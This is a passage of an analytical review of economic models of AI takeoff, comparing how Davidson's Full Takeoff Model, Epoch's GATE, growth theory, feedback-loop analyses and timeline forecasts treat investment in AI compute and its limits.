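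This happens because the code's formula for filling in the compute requirements for other shares of tasks uses the gap between 20% and 100% to set the spacing below 20% as well. With a gap of 10,000, AI able to do 6% of tasks needs about 20 times less compute than AI able to do 20%, and with a gap of ten million, it needs about 200 times less. The wider gap therefore lowers the 6% threshold tenfold, and investment rises earlier.

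The critic rewrote the formula so that the requirements below 20% depend only on the requirement at 20%, and wake-up then stayed where it was. Davidson, who commented on a draft, replied that the original link has some logic, because if tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, one should expect tasks below it to be closer together too. That justifies some connection, but not this particular one. The formula conflicts with Davidson's own report, which says the gap between 1% and 20% is probably at least about as big as the gap between 20% and 100%. With his default settings, requirements rise only a hundredfold from the easiest tasks to 20%, but ten-thousandfold from 20% to 100%. When the critic adjusted the lower part to match Davidson's stated view, full automation arrived a little over two years sooner.

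The formula is easy to fix. A harder problem is that wake-up is permanent. The critic describes a scenario where AI automates the easy tasks but stalls on harder ones for lack of good training data, so investors lose interest and progress slows further. The model can't produce this scenario because, after wake-up, spending grows at a preset rate until it reaches a limit. Davidson's conclusion that takeoff is unlikely to last more than ten years, unless full automation is very hard to develop, depends partly on wake-up being permanent. He supports the conclusion by arguing that AI progress is already fast and will probably get faster once AI can do 20% of tasks. The critic replies that this argument is circular if it rests on the model, and that Davidson otherwise needs to defend it separately.

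Another reviewer argued that automation would raise world output by less than the model implies, which would leave less money to reinvest. The reviewer later accepted that investment could still rise if the world spent a larger share of its output on AI. The rule assumes exactly this, so the objection matters little in the first years after wake-up and more later, when spending nears its limits. The same reviewer expected more research money to be wasted in AI than in other fields, because AI would attract many investors who know little about it. A commenter agreed that there could be more hype around AI than around anything before it, but doubted that this would change the results much.

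### Did investors wake up early?

The growth of AI spending since 2023 looks more like Davidson's description of wake-up than his forecast for the years before it. Epoch AI's figures, given earlier, for the computing power of AI chips sold and their performance per dollar imply that spending on the chips rose roughly elevenfold in three years, or 2.2-fold a year. Even after wake-up, Davidson expected spending to grow about 1.25-fold a year, and he would have been surprised by more than 1.5-fold.

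The comparison is imperfect because he was estimating how fast the world could expand total chip production. Some of the recent growth came from factories switching from other products, and some of the spending went to higher profit margins for chip sellers, which he deliberately left out. But his 22% was meant to be the growth rate when the world was trying as hard as it could to buy more chips, and purchases of AI chips have grown much faster.

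They did this long before AI was earning close to $3 trillion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was a little over $20 billion. But Davidson's trigger depends on what AI can do, and nobody has a direct measure of the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. He says most of his capability measures are hard to observe.

Training compute can be used as an indirect check. Suppose that effective compute in the largest training run has grown about tenfold a year since mid-2022, as it would if software efficiency grew threefold a year and compute grew slightly more than threefold. With Davidson's median requirements, it would reach the 6% threshold in the second half of 2028. He also considered a much lower requirement of about 10^31 operations for full automation. With that figure and a gap of a thousand instead of ten thousand, it would have reached the threshold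 around the start of 2025. The surge in spending came before both dates.

So the 6% default seems too late as a description of what investors did, and Davidson's remark that demos would probably wake them much earlier seems more accurate. But 2023 may have been only a partial wake-up. Davidson had in mind governments and militaries as well as technology companies, and budgets in the trillions. If they have yet to commit that kind of money, spending could accelerate again. The model has a single switch, so it can't represent investors who wake up in stages.

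An early wake-up also limits how quickly later spending can increase training compute. Davidson points out that the surest way to avoid a sudden hundredfold jump in training compute is to scale up before AI becomes very capable, because few chips are then left to divert to training. The faster companies expand their training runs now, the more any later acceleration depends on new chip factories.

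## How does GATE decide how much to invest?

Unlike Davidson's model, *GATE* explains why every dollar is spent, but it does so by assuming a single decision-maker. This social planner controls the whole world's output and divides it up to make people as well off as possible over time. By default, the planner has perfect foresight, so it knows in advance how much compute each stage of automation needs and what the economy will gain from it.

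### The planner's problem

Each year, the planner divides world output between consumption, compute hardware, hardware research, software research, and all other capital, such as machines and buildings. The five amounts can't add up to more than the world produces:

L·c + I_Q + R_H + R_S + I_K ≤ Y

Y is world output, which starts at about $110 trillion a year. L is the number of workers and c is consumption per worker, so L·c is total consumption. I_Q is spending on compute hardware, including chips, chip factories and data centers. R_H and R_S are spending on hardware and software research, and I_K is spending on other capital. The planner can't borrow, because there is no one outside the world economy to lend. Every extra dollar spent on chips must therefore come from consumption or another investment.

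The planner chooses these amounts to maximize welfare, W:

W = ∫ e^(−(β − n)·t) · (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ) dt

The integral adds up the benefit people get from consumption at every future time t. The discount rate β, 5% a year by default, makes later benefits count for less. Population growth n, 0.25% a year, offsets this slightly because more people will be alive to benefit. Risk aversion γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer (GATE's own symbol is η, used above for the price elasticity of demand). At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to people who consume twice as much, and about 3.5% as much to people who consume ten times as much.

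Hardware spending adds to the stock of compute, Q:

yearly change in Q = H·N − δ·Q

H is the compute that a dollar buys at ordinary prices, N is what the newly installed compute would cost at those prices, and δ is the share of the compute stock that fails each year (30%). The planner also decides how to split compute between training and inference.

The program searches for the best plan because no formula gives it. It starts with a guess at the choices for every year, then repeatedly changes them in whichever direction raises W. With five free choices a year over about 160 years, it adjusts some 800 numbers at once. Spending in the first year therefore depends on how it will benefit people decades later.

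### Why the planner invests before AI earns anything

By default in GATE, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. It begins to take over new tasks when a training run reaches about 10^30.6 effective operations, and automating everything takes a run of 10^36.5. The largest run at the start is 5 × 10^25. Extra inference compute can make up part of the difference, but the largest run still has to grow more than two hundredfold before AI can do any new tasks. Investors therefore have to pay for larger training runs before new tasks bring in any revenue.

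GATE's planner will give up consumption now to get the gains from AI sooner, as a simplified example shows. Suppose AI will raise everyone's consumption tenfold in 15 years, all at once, and spending more now would make that happen a year sooner. With the default discount rate and risk aversion, the extra year of higher consumption is worth giving up a fifth of today's consumption for about three years. This comparison doesn't depend on AI's current earnings.

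The planner has reasons to invest early instead of waiting until just before automation begins, even though chips wear out and get cheaper. Research results accumulate, and so does training compute, which never depreciates in *GATE*. Waiting also makes the later build-up more expensive, because the price of new compute rises with the size of the purchase relative to the existing stock. Under the default settings, installing as much compute in a year as already exists costs ten times the ordinary price. If the stock were twice as large, the same purchase would cost less than four times the ordinary price.

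GATE's investment decisions depend on perfect foresight. The planner knows that a training run two hundred times larger will work and that further scaling will lead to full automation, so it doesn't have to weigh the risk of failure against the consumption it gives up.

### What restrains the spending

Adjustment costs, the extra cost of building quickly, are the strongest restraint on hardware purchases. Let x be the compute installed in a year as a share of the existing stock. To install it, the planner has to spend

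I_Q = (Q / H) · ((1 + a_Q·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a_Q)

Q / H is what the existing stock would cost at ordinary prices. The adjustment timescale a_Q, two years by default, sets how fast purchases can go before they become expensive, and the exponent χ, four by default, sets how steeply the cost then rises. Very small purchases cost the ordinary price. The table covers larger purchases at the default values.

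| Compute installed in a year, as a share of the stock | Yearly growth of the stock after depreciation | Average cost, as a multiple of the ordinary price |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.2-fold | 3.8 |
| 100% | 2.0-fold | 10 |
| 150% | 3.3-fold | 21 |
| 200% | 5.5-fold | 39 |

For large purchases, installed compute grows with only about the fourth root of spending. Spending a hundred times as much on hardware therefore adds chips only three or four times as fast, and most of the extra money goes to the higher cost of buying quickly.

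In the two-equation model, doubling the reinvestment rate made compute's growth rate jump from 1.7 to 3.7. With GATE's adjustment costs, the same doubling would raise it only to about 2.2. The steady growth rate would still be 1.7, because the cost multiple depends on how fast the compute stock is growing, not on its size.

The default timescale has some evidence behind it. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factories from 1990 to 2020, in which construction took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region. The exponent is a judgment. *GATE* uses an exponent of two for ordinary capital and assumes a higher one for compute, between three and five, because the chip supply chain is hard to expand. One of the paper's examples seems to swap the share of money lost with the share kept. It gives a loss of about 70% for spending 100% of the stock's value in a year, with an exponent of two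 and a timescale of one year, but the paper's formula gives about 27%. With the default settings for compute, the formula gives 63%.

Those defaults look too steep for recent years. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which under the defaults should have cost 21 times the ordinary price. Buyers instead got more performance per dollar each year. GATE bases its ordinary price on Nvidia's H100, which sold at boom prices, so that price may already include some of the extra cost of fast growth. Chip factories could also switch capacity from other products to AI chips. Once they have no more capacity to switch, the steep costs may become more realistic.

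Research spending has diminishing returns in GATE. The growth rate of chip or software efficiency depends on research spending raised to the power 0.14, so doubling the budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. Progress also slows as efficiency improves, by about 5% for each doubling of chip efficiency and about 20% for each doubling of software efficiency. GATE's estimates of what research labor achieves are close to Davidson's, but its modelers assume that 1% more money adds only about 0.35% more research labor. If research spending keeps doubling, chip efficiency eventually doubles about 1.8 times for each doubling of spending, and software efficiency doubles less than 0.5 times.

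By default, GATE also caps efficiency at 10,000 times its starting level for software and 100,000 times for chips. Efficiency growth slows steadily as it approaches these caps. After a hundredfold improvement in software, halfway to its cap on a logarithmic scale, the same conditions would produce half as much growth.

The discount rate (β) and risk aversion (γ) restrain every kind of investment. The planner will give up consumption for an investment only if it returns at least β plus γ times the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption grows 3% a year, the required return is about 9%. If it grows 20% a year, the required return is about 34%, because people will soon be so rich that an extra dollar will matter little to them. An AI investment can still earn that return because it makes the whole boom arrive sooner.

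### What GATE predicts

Epoch reported in its March 2025 announcement of *GATE* that, even with these restraints, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level then. The planner moves resources from conventional capital into chip factories and data centers before AI generates much value. Even with modest returns to research, effective compute in the model consistently grows enough to automate most tasks within two decades. Meanwhile, the world economy grows at two to twenty times its usual 3% a year.

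With the default settings, the planner immediately sends 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Epoch calls this prediction unrealistic and mentions it alongside the assumption that AI can replace people at every task without a body, though in practice it would often need robots. The size of the jump also depends on how freely the planner can shift output from consumption to investment. Adjustment costs make hurried construction wasteful, but the planner can cut world consumption in the first year without the agreement of households and governments, which it would need in reality.

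The compute stock also grows more slowly than spending of 20% of output suggests. If most of the $20 trillion went to hardware, the planner would be spending almost a hundred times GATE's starting level of $200 billion a year, but under the fourth-root rule chips would arrive only about three or four times as fast.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin say in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* that GATE's default scenario has the world economy growing 23% in 2027. (They sometimes say 27%, apparently by mistake.) Epoch's paper and announcement don't give a figure for 2027, but 23% is within the announcement's range of about 6% to 60%. The date also fits the default settings. AI needs a more than two hundredfold increase in effective training compute before it can do new tasks, which takes a little over two years if that compute grows tenfold a year from the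 start of 2025.

Both economists put the chance of growth that fast at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. Benzell estimated that even if AI could match people at every non-physical task tomorrow, only about a quarter of the world's work could be automated without new equipment. Growth that fast would require automating nearly all of that quarter at once. This is a strong objection to the date. By default, GATE assumes that AI is put to work on a task as soon as this is worthwhile, and that the people who were doing it move to another task immediately.

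The two also changed the settings in Epoch's online version. Fradkin narrowed the range of training compute over which automation happens, which makes it start later, but the boom moved only from 2027 to 2028. Benzell chose the most pessimistic values the program allows and still got 10% world growth in 2030. He concluded that the model should at least allow for a future without a takeoff. A user can therefore change the settings a great deal without testing the most important assumption, that enough compute will eventually automate everything.

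Epoch AI tells users to rely on GATE for the general pattern of AI automation and describes its numbers as much less reliable. GATE's search for the best plan can also go wrong at some settings, so Epoch suggests checking surprising results by changing the inputs slightly.

### A planner with doubts

Epoch offers two optional add-ons that remove some of the planner's advantages. The first takes away the certainty that AI will reach full automation.

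With the uncertainty add-on, the planner considers several possible automation paths, five by default, and gives each a probability. The paths all have the same shape at first, but all except one level off at some share of tasks, after which more training compute automates no more tasks. The planner chooses the spending that gives the highest probability-weighted average welfare across the paths, and prepares different plans for what the evidence might later show.

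Suppose four of the paths level off at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of tasks, the fifth reaches 100%, and the planner gives each a probability of one in five. While AI does less than 20% of tasks, the planner can't tell the paths apart. Once AI passes 20%, the planner drops the path that levels off there and gives each of the other four a probability of one in four. Past 80%, only the path to full automation is left. The planner learns whether automation levels off at a given share only by training a system large enough to go past it, so investment also provides information.

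The planner in *GATE* learns from the share of tasks that AI has automated at each level of training compute. It doesn't learn from revenue or profits, because the model has no prices. Suppose AI learns to do 30% of tasks, but companies compete so hard that all of them lose money. The planner would become more confident and might spend more, while a bank looking at the same companies might stop lending. If a company instead made large profits from a few tasks, that would impress the bank but wouldn't change the planner's beliefs. Slow adoption doesn't delay the planner's learning either, although real investors could wait years to see what a new system earns.

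The add-on limits the planner's doubts in other ways. The planner still knows exactly how much compute the first new tasks need, because all the paths agree about the early stages. The true path also leads to full automation in every simulation, because Epoch wanted to study the transition to AI that can do everything. So the planner can allow for a plateau but never reaches one, and all the news it gets is good. Davidson's model has the same gap because its wake-up is permanent. Epoch expects uncertainty to reduce or delay investment compared with perfect foresight.

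The second add-on concerns research. When a company finds a better algorithm or chip design, its competitors often copy it, so the company gets only part of the benefit and has less reason to pay for the work. The planner counts the whole benefit, including the part that goes to competitors and customers. Epoch thinks this could push the model's forecasts well above what real markets would produce.

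The research wedge, ξ, makes the planner undervalue research. At the default value of eight, the planner plans the entire future as if each research dollar counted for only 12.5 cents. The program then runs this plan with the true returns. Each year, chips and software improve faster than the planner expected, but the planner never revises the plan. Epoch chose not to recompute the plan every year because that would take far more computing time.

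The effect of a wedge of eight is unclear because the paper describes it in two ways. In one place, the planner underestimates the returns to research by a factor of ξ, which would be a drastic change. The main text instead describes dividing research spending by eight inside GATE's growth equation. If the program does this, the planner expects research to deliver about 75% of its true progress. The reduction is this small because the equation raises spending to the power of 0.14, which also limits the effect of a bigger budget.

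The wedge also applies only to research, so the planner still counts the full benefit of every chip and training run. No setting of ξ therefore represents Davidson's worry that AI companies might capture too little value to pay for large training runs.

### One planner in place of competing companies

Epoch's modelers chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. They describe the result as a benchmark for an economy with few frictions, and they think it could be a reasonable forecast if the important markets are competitive. Their list of omissions includes the possibility that a company with little competition might hold back a new system or release it early, since the planner has no rivals to consider.

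The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, called the planner a reasonable place to start and recommended publication. He wanted the paper to explain that, research spillovers aside, markets would lead to the same investments as a planner if they were complete enough. Markets are complete when people can trade everything that matters to them, including insurance against future events. Companies would then pay the full cost of what they use and receive the full value of what they make, so maximizing profit would lead them to the planner's choices.

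AI companies are far from meeting these conditions, and the critics disagree about how this affects investment. Fradkin thinks companies would probably invest too little because they capture so little of the benefit. Benzell points to racing, in which each company trains its own version of much the same system. He would divide GATE's training compute by five, for the five leading laboratories, though he notes that this might mean a delay of only a year. If compute grows tenfold a year, a fivefold reduction is a delay of about eight months, so duplication matters much less than whether companies can raise the money.

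Golub suggests that a market where the winner takes nearly everything could push investment up, because companies might spend heavily on research early to secure a later monopoly, as if they were subsidized. He also doubts that the world does too little AI research, because companies don't bear the consequences of the dangers they create, such as misuse of biology or loss of control over weapons. The research wedge can only reduce the planner's research, so it can't represent a race. Golub suggests adding taxes and subsidies on investment to the model, which he thinks would be easy and might change the timelines a lot. Subsidies could represent a race, and taxes could represent companies keeping little of the value they create.

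Golub's other main concern was how human work and AI combine. GATE uses one fixed number for how well tasks substitute for each other, but he expects the relationship to change as AI goes from helping experts to replacing or supervising them. He suspected that many of the model's broad conclusions might not hold if this number changed. He also asked for a clearer explanation of the adjustment costs, particularly those for ordinary capital.

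*GATE* is hard to test against current data because it has no companies or prices. The paper notes that a version with markets would produce wages and interest rates. Because market prices partly reflect what people expect, researchers could compare these with real ones before automation arrives. For instance, if investors expected the boom that GATE's planner foresees, the required returns calculated above suggest that interest rates should already be very high.

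Benzell would replace the planner's saving decision with a fixed saving rate, the share of output that the world invests, set by the user. He has urged Tamay Besiroglu, one of the model's developers, to allow this. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, he gives two reasons why one household's preferences can't determine the saving rate. Full automation would shift the two-thirds of income that workers now receive to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. Governments can also change the rate directly, for example by running large deficits or paying for a national AI project.

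His proposal would make the model easier to understand and let users test the saving rate by itself. But it would remove the planner's main reason for investing early, because saving would no longer respond to the future effects of AI. Users would still need another rule for how much of the savings goes to compute rather than to houses, roads and factories.

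## How do other models treat compute spending?

The fixed saving rate that Benzell recommends for *GATE* is an old assumption in growth theory. Aghion, Jones and Jones use it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, and Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of self-improving AI back to that paper.

### Saving a share of income

Aghion, Jones and Jones start from an idea of the economist Joseph Zeira. An economy has many tasks, machines do a share α of them, and people do the rest:

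Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital and L is labor. Each year people invest a share s of output, while a share δ of the capital wears out:

yearly change in K = s·Y − δ·K

The compute equation in the two-equation model has the same form, with AI revenue in place of the whole economy's output. If technology improves at a rate g and the number of workers stays the same, output eventually grows at g / (1 − α), so α has the same role as the revenue elasticity ε in the two-equation model. With technology improving 1% a year, output grows 1.5% a year when machines do a third of tasks (α = 1/3), 3% when they do two-thirds, and 10% when they do nine-tenths. The saving rate, like the reinvestment rate in the two-equation model, doesn't affect long-run growth.

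Once machines do everything, α is one and output is simply A·K. Capital then grows at s·A − δ, so a higher saving rate means faster growth. Suppose people save 25% of income (s) and 5% of capital wears out each year (δ). If a dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year (A), capital grows 5% a year. If better technology raises that to 80 cents, capital grows 15% a year, and growth keeps speeding up as long as technology improves. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many such models and find that the jump in growth holds across them when machines can make more machines without human help.

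Without full automation, the result depends on how well tasks substitute for one another. In Zeira's version, plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work fairly easily. Aghion, Jones and Jones also study an economy where tasks are complements, as in *GATE*. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one-half and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output per person grows about 2% a year in the long run, so automation can continue for decades without a boom.

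These equations have no separate term for compute. If AI adds 10% to output, investment rises by 10%, and the money buys whatever machines the economy needs. AI raises investment by raising everyone's income, and nobody invests early in the hope that AI will pay later.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, applies the same framework to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. The model ranks tasks by complexity, and machines take over more complex ones as technology improves. The outcome depends on how complexity is distributed across tasks. If complexity has no upper limit, people always have some work that machines can't do. Korinek summarizes the scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In the baseline AGI scenario, complexity has an upper limit that machines reach within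 20 years. In the aggressive scenario, very complex tasks are rarer and machines reach the limit within five years. These time frames match the range that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave for the arrival of AGI.

Saving matters in these scenarios mainly for wages. If tasks are automated faster than capital accumulates to perform them, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks and their wages fall. At full automation, wages collapse. But extra saving doesn't bring full automation forward, because Korinek and Suh set the speed of technical progress by assumption. Their model can show what a five-year takeoff would do to an economy, but not whether more spending on compute would shorten a twenty-year takeoff to five.

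### Adding up the loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links several research sectors, such as software and hardware, to the economy that funds them. In the model, progress in one sector helps the others, and higher output finances more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

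The calculation uses a matrix of elasticities. Each entry gives the percentage increase in yearly additions to one quantity (such as the compute stock) when another (such as software efficiency) rises by 1%. Growth accelerates on its own when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is greater than one.

Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can sustain each other. In a made-up example with only software and compute, 1% more software efficiency raises the yearly gain in software by 0.6%, and 1% more compute raises it by 0.5%. Revenue pays for new compute, so 1% more of either raises compute purchases by ε%. Alone, the software loop fades because its strength is 0.6, which is below one, and the revenue loop fades if ε is below one. Together, they accelerate once ε exceeds 0.44.

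Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simulation to trends in AI progress, then fully automate software research and automate just 5% of tasks in other sectors. Within six years the simulation reaches a singularity, where the equations give infinite output at a finite date. They also report that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough. That condition is a major caveat for questions about spending, because the simulation assumes both the 5% and the full automation of software research without modeling the spending needed to achieve them.

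Cunningham and colleagues build on this framework and include revenue-funded compute as one of their loops. The output that pays for the compute can be either world output or a single AI company's revenue, and they consider the company-level loop "self-evidently already occurring". They also suggest that output could be read more broadly as an AI company's whole budget. The loop's strength would then include how much extra money investors offer when the company's models improve.

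Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds up three channels. If we leave out data, which they treat much like compute, and write ε for the revenue elasticity, it becomes

v + ε + ε·r·m > 1

The first term, v, is the strength of the loop in which better AI speeds up software research. The second covers the loop from the two-equation model, where revenue buys compute for training. The third covers revenue spent on research compute, both for experiments and for running AI researchers. It depends on the return to research, r, which is the percentage rise in software efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort, and on m, the share of research spending that goes to compute.

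Cunningham and colleagues then put numbers on v alone, leaving out the economic loops for simplicity and because they expect those loops to be slower. They set r to one because research effort and software efficiency have both grown about threefold a year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. In a regression across models, each 2.7-fold increase in compute goes with about 6.5 more ECI points. Software progress therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive (1 / 6.5).

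Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9% a point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. The score rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early studies found no clear speedup from AI coding tools, but Anthropic's staff later reported working four times faster with them. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop isn't currently strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

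That conclusion could change if revenue can pay for compute. At 9% a point, v is about 0.56. An estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would make m about two-thirds. The sum then passes one when ε is above about 0.26. Their method probably overstates v, because a fourfold speedup of human work speeds up research less than fourfold when much of research is waiting for experiments. If the speedup applies only to the third of spending that goes to people, v is about 0.19 and ε has to be above 0.49. The rough evidence on ε gave a range from a quarter to a half, almost exactly the range between these two thresholds, so it doesn't settle whether the conclusion changes.

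There are three good reasons to discount this sum. First, the condition assumes that 1% more money always buys 1% more compute, which is plausible for one company but not for a whole industry competing for the output of the same chip factories. Second, the loop through new data centers takes years, while the software loop takes months, so acceleration could be slow even if the sum is above one. Third, r may now be below one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing that much faster without a matching jump in software progress, each extra unit of effort achieves less.

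### Compute growth as an input

Many forecasters of AI timelines choose the path of compute in advance, as Cotra did, instead of modeling how revenue affects it. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) is the most detailed example. It takes growth in compute and in the number of human researchers as given, and allows both to slow as companies reach limits on chips, investment, energy and hiring. For *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario about AI taking over its own research, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected the growth of the world's AI compute from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain.

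The model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that the leading company would lay off its human software engineers to keep using. After that, AI gets better at choosing research directions and eventually outperforms people at all of AI research. In most simulations, most of the progress toward AGI comes from software, so the lack of a revenue loop in the model matters less. The omission matters more in simulations where the software loop dies out and further progress requires more compute.

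In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also treats compute as an input, but it uses eight parameters instead of the 33 in AI Futures Project's model. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, METR's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032.

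Forecasts like these can go out of date when spending differs from what the forecaster expected. The AI Futures Project reports that the Full Takeoff Model gave AGI in 2040 with Davidson's original settings, and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because both compute and algorithms had improved faster than he assumed. *GATE*'s default settings give 2034.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added AI company revenue to its model as a way to estimate AI's abilities. The forecasters fitted a curve relating the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to its ECI score, and guessed how much revenue a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. The curve converts that revenue into an ECI score, and the model predicts when AI will reach that score. Higher revenue doesn't lead to more compute in this method.

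Two other ways of setting the ability level gave similar dates. The forecasters put the most weight on how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo guesses that AI now doubles their speed, that the gain beyond normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speedup. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

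The forecasters' revenue curve also implies an estimate of the revenue elasticity, ε, though they weren't trying to measure it. They found that revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. On Cunningham and colleagues' slope, a 15-point gain takes about ten times more effective compute, so ε for the leading company is about one, the level at which the revenue loop sustains itself. The forecasters expect growth to slow and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year while the score rises 15 points a year, which implies an ε of 0.7 to 0.85. Cunningham and colleagues put typical revenue growth at the leading laboratories at about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception. At the same rate of improvement, threefold growth implies an ε of 0.48.

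I would not apply the figure of one to the whole industry, and the AI Futures forecasters list some of the reasons. Revenue also depends on a company's profit margin and the share of its compute it uses to serve customers, both of which can rise for a while without any change in ability. In the two-equation model, even an ε of 0.7 would make compute grow 35-fold a year, about ten times the observed rate, unless the reinvestment rate was falling quickly or chip makers couldn't keep up.

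The compute inputs to the model had not changed since December 2025. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, wrote in August that he now expected higher capital spending. The model also leaves out any unusual acceleration in chip production during takeoff. Halstead thinks that including it would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely, so he corrects for it by hand, randomly assigning each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit. This replaces a feedback loop with a guess about its effect, and it doesn't separate the effect of AI designing better chips from that of investors buying more of them.

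### Companies that compete

A company that wins customers from its rivals can earn far more from a better model than the industry does. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* has a formula for this. Each business customer picks one AI supplier according to the quality of its model, its price and personal taste. Company i's share of the market is

s_i = K_i^θ·e^(−p_i) / (the sum of the same expression over all companies)

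K_i is the company's "digital intelligence capital", roughly the accumulated quality of its AI, and p_i is its price. θ measures how much customers care about quality. If two companies charge the same price, the one with twice as much capital gets two-thirds of the market when θ is one and four-fifths when θ is two.

Suppose five equal companies compete and θ is one. A company that raises its capital by 1% while the others don't increases its market share by about 0.8%. If all five raise their capital by 1%, their shares stay the same. Each company therefore sees a good return on extra training compute even when the industry as a whole gets little for it, and a company that doesn't invest finds that its existing capital loses value as the others improve. Limits on inference compute weaken this competition, because a company with no spare chips can't win many customers by cutting its price.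 Prices can therefore stay well above cost.

*Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, models two developers that choose how capable to make their AI and then set prices. Each anticipates the price war when it invests, so its investment depends on expected profit. If the potential market is too small, revenue can't sustain both developers and only one remains. In an intermediate range of market sizes, which ends at around $170.5 billion under the study's assumptions, both survive and at least one runs entirely on renewable power.

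Both of these models add a motive for spending that the social planner in *GATE* doesn't have and the saving models can't represent, but neither describes a takeoff. They have no tasks for AI to automate and no research sector, and in *Power Couple?* the developers make their choices once, so this year's profit never pays for next year's chips.

### The models side by side

| Model | What compute spending responds to | Key parameter and its value | Result |
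|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | AI's abilities, through a single switch to faster growth | Switch at 6% of cognitive tasks; world spending on compute then grows 22% a year | About three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
| *GATE* | Future benefits to the whole economy, which the planner foresees | Adjustment-cost exponent of 4 and timescale of two years, starting from $200 billion a year | 20% of world output goes to AI at once |
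| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Total income, through saving | Share of tasks that machines do (α) | Long-run growth of g / (1 − α), accelerating once α is one |
| *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* | Total income, through saving | Upper limit on task complexity, which machines reach in 20 or 5 years | Wages collapse at full automation |
| Davidson and colleagues | Total output, part of which finances research | Full automation of software research, 5% elsewhere | Singularity within six years |
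| Cunningham and colleagues | World output or company revenue in the theory; left out of the calibration | 15% more research productivity needed per ECI point, about 9% observed | Software loop too weak to sustain itself so far |
| AI Futures Project | Nothing; the forecasters set compute growth | Automated coder at a twentyfold coding speedup (Kokotajlo's simplified version) | Automated coder around mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, April 2026) |
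| METR | Nothing; current growth continues | Current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress | More than 99% of AI research automated in late 2032 |
| *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* | The value of better AI relative to rivals' | Customers' sensitivity to quality (θ), with no measured value | Each company gains from investments that cancel out across the industry |
| *Power Couple?* | Expected profit after price competition | Market potential, with an upper threshold near $170.5 billion | One developer in a small market, two in a larger one |

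## How large a share of world output can AI compute take?

Spending on AI can grow much faster than the world economy only while it is a small part of that economy. The research firm TS Lombard expects the world to spend $800 billion on AI and data centers in 2026 (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). If that figure quadrupled every year, it would exceed world output within four years. A model in which AI's success keeps paying for more compute therefore needs a limit on spending, or it will predict purchases of more chips than the world could make.

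Modelers limit compute's share of world output in two ways. The first, used in the Full Takeoff Model, is a maximum share that can be spent on compute. The maximum has no effect until spending reaches it, and from then on spending can grow only as fast as output. The second is to make compute more expensive the faster people buy it, as the adjustment costs in *GATE* do. This sets no maximum share, and spending stops rising when the next chip costs more than it is worth.

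An adjustment cost limits how fast compute spending can grow, whereas a ceiling limits its size. In GATE, a planner that spread the build-up over thirty years could devote a large share of output to compute without paying the steepest prices. A ceiling of 10% of output applies however slowly spending rises. Ceilings are easier to compare with history, but the modeler has to choose the number in advance.

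### The ceilings in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson gives one set of ceilings in his *Takeoff speeds report* and a partly different set in the summary on the website of its publisher, Open Philanthropy.

| Spending | Ceiling in the full report | Ceiling in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| All compute worldwide | 10% of world output (30% in some passages) | – |
| Largest training run | 10% of the world's yearly compute | About 1% of world output |
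| Hardware research | 3% of world output | 1% of world output |
| Software research | – | AI systems doing this research use at most about 20% of the world's compute |

Davidson bases his ceiling on compute spending on wages, which he puts at about 60% of world output. He reasons that once AI does the work of human brains, the world might pay a similar share to rent the chips that AI runs on. He then lowers the figure to 10%, because running AI has other costs and because the world might pay less for AI's work than it now pays people. That could happen if a shortage of machines and materials limited production, so that extra thinking added little.

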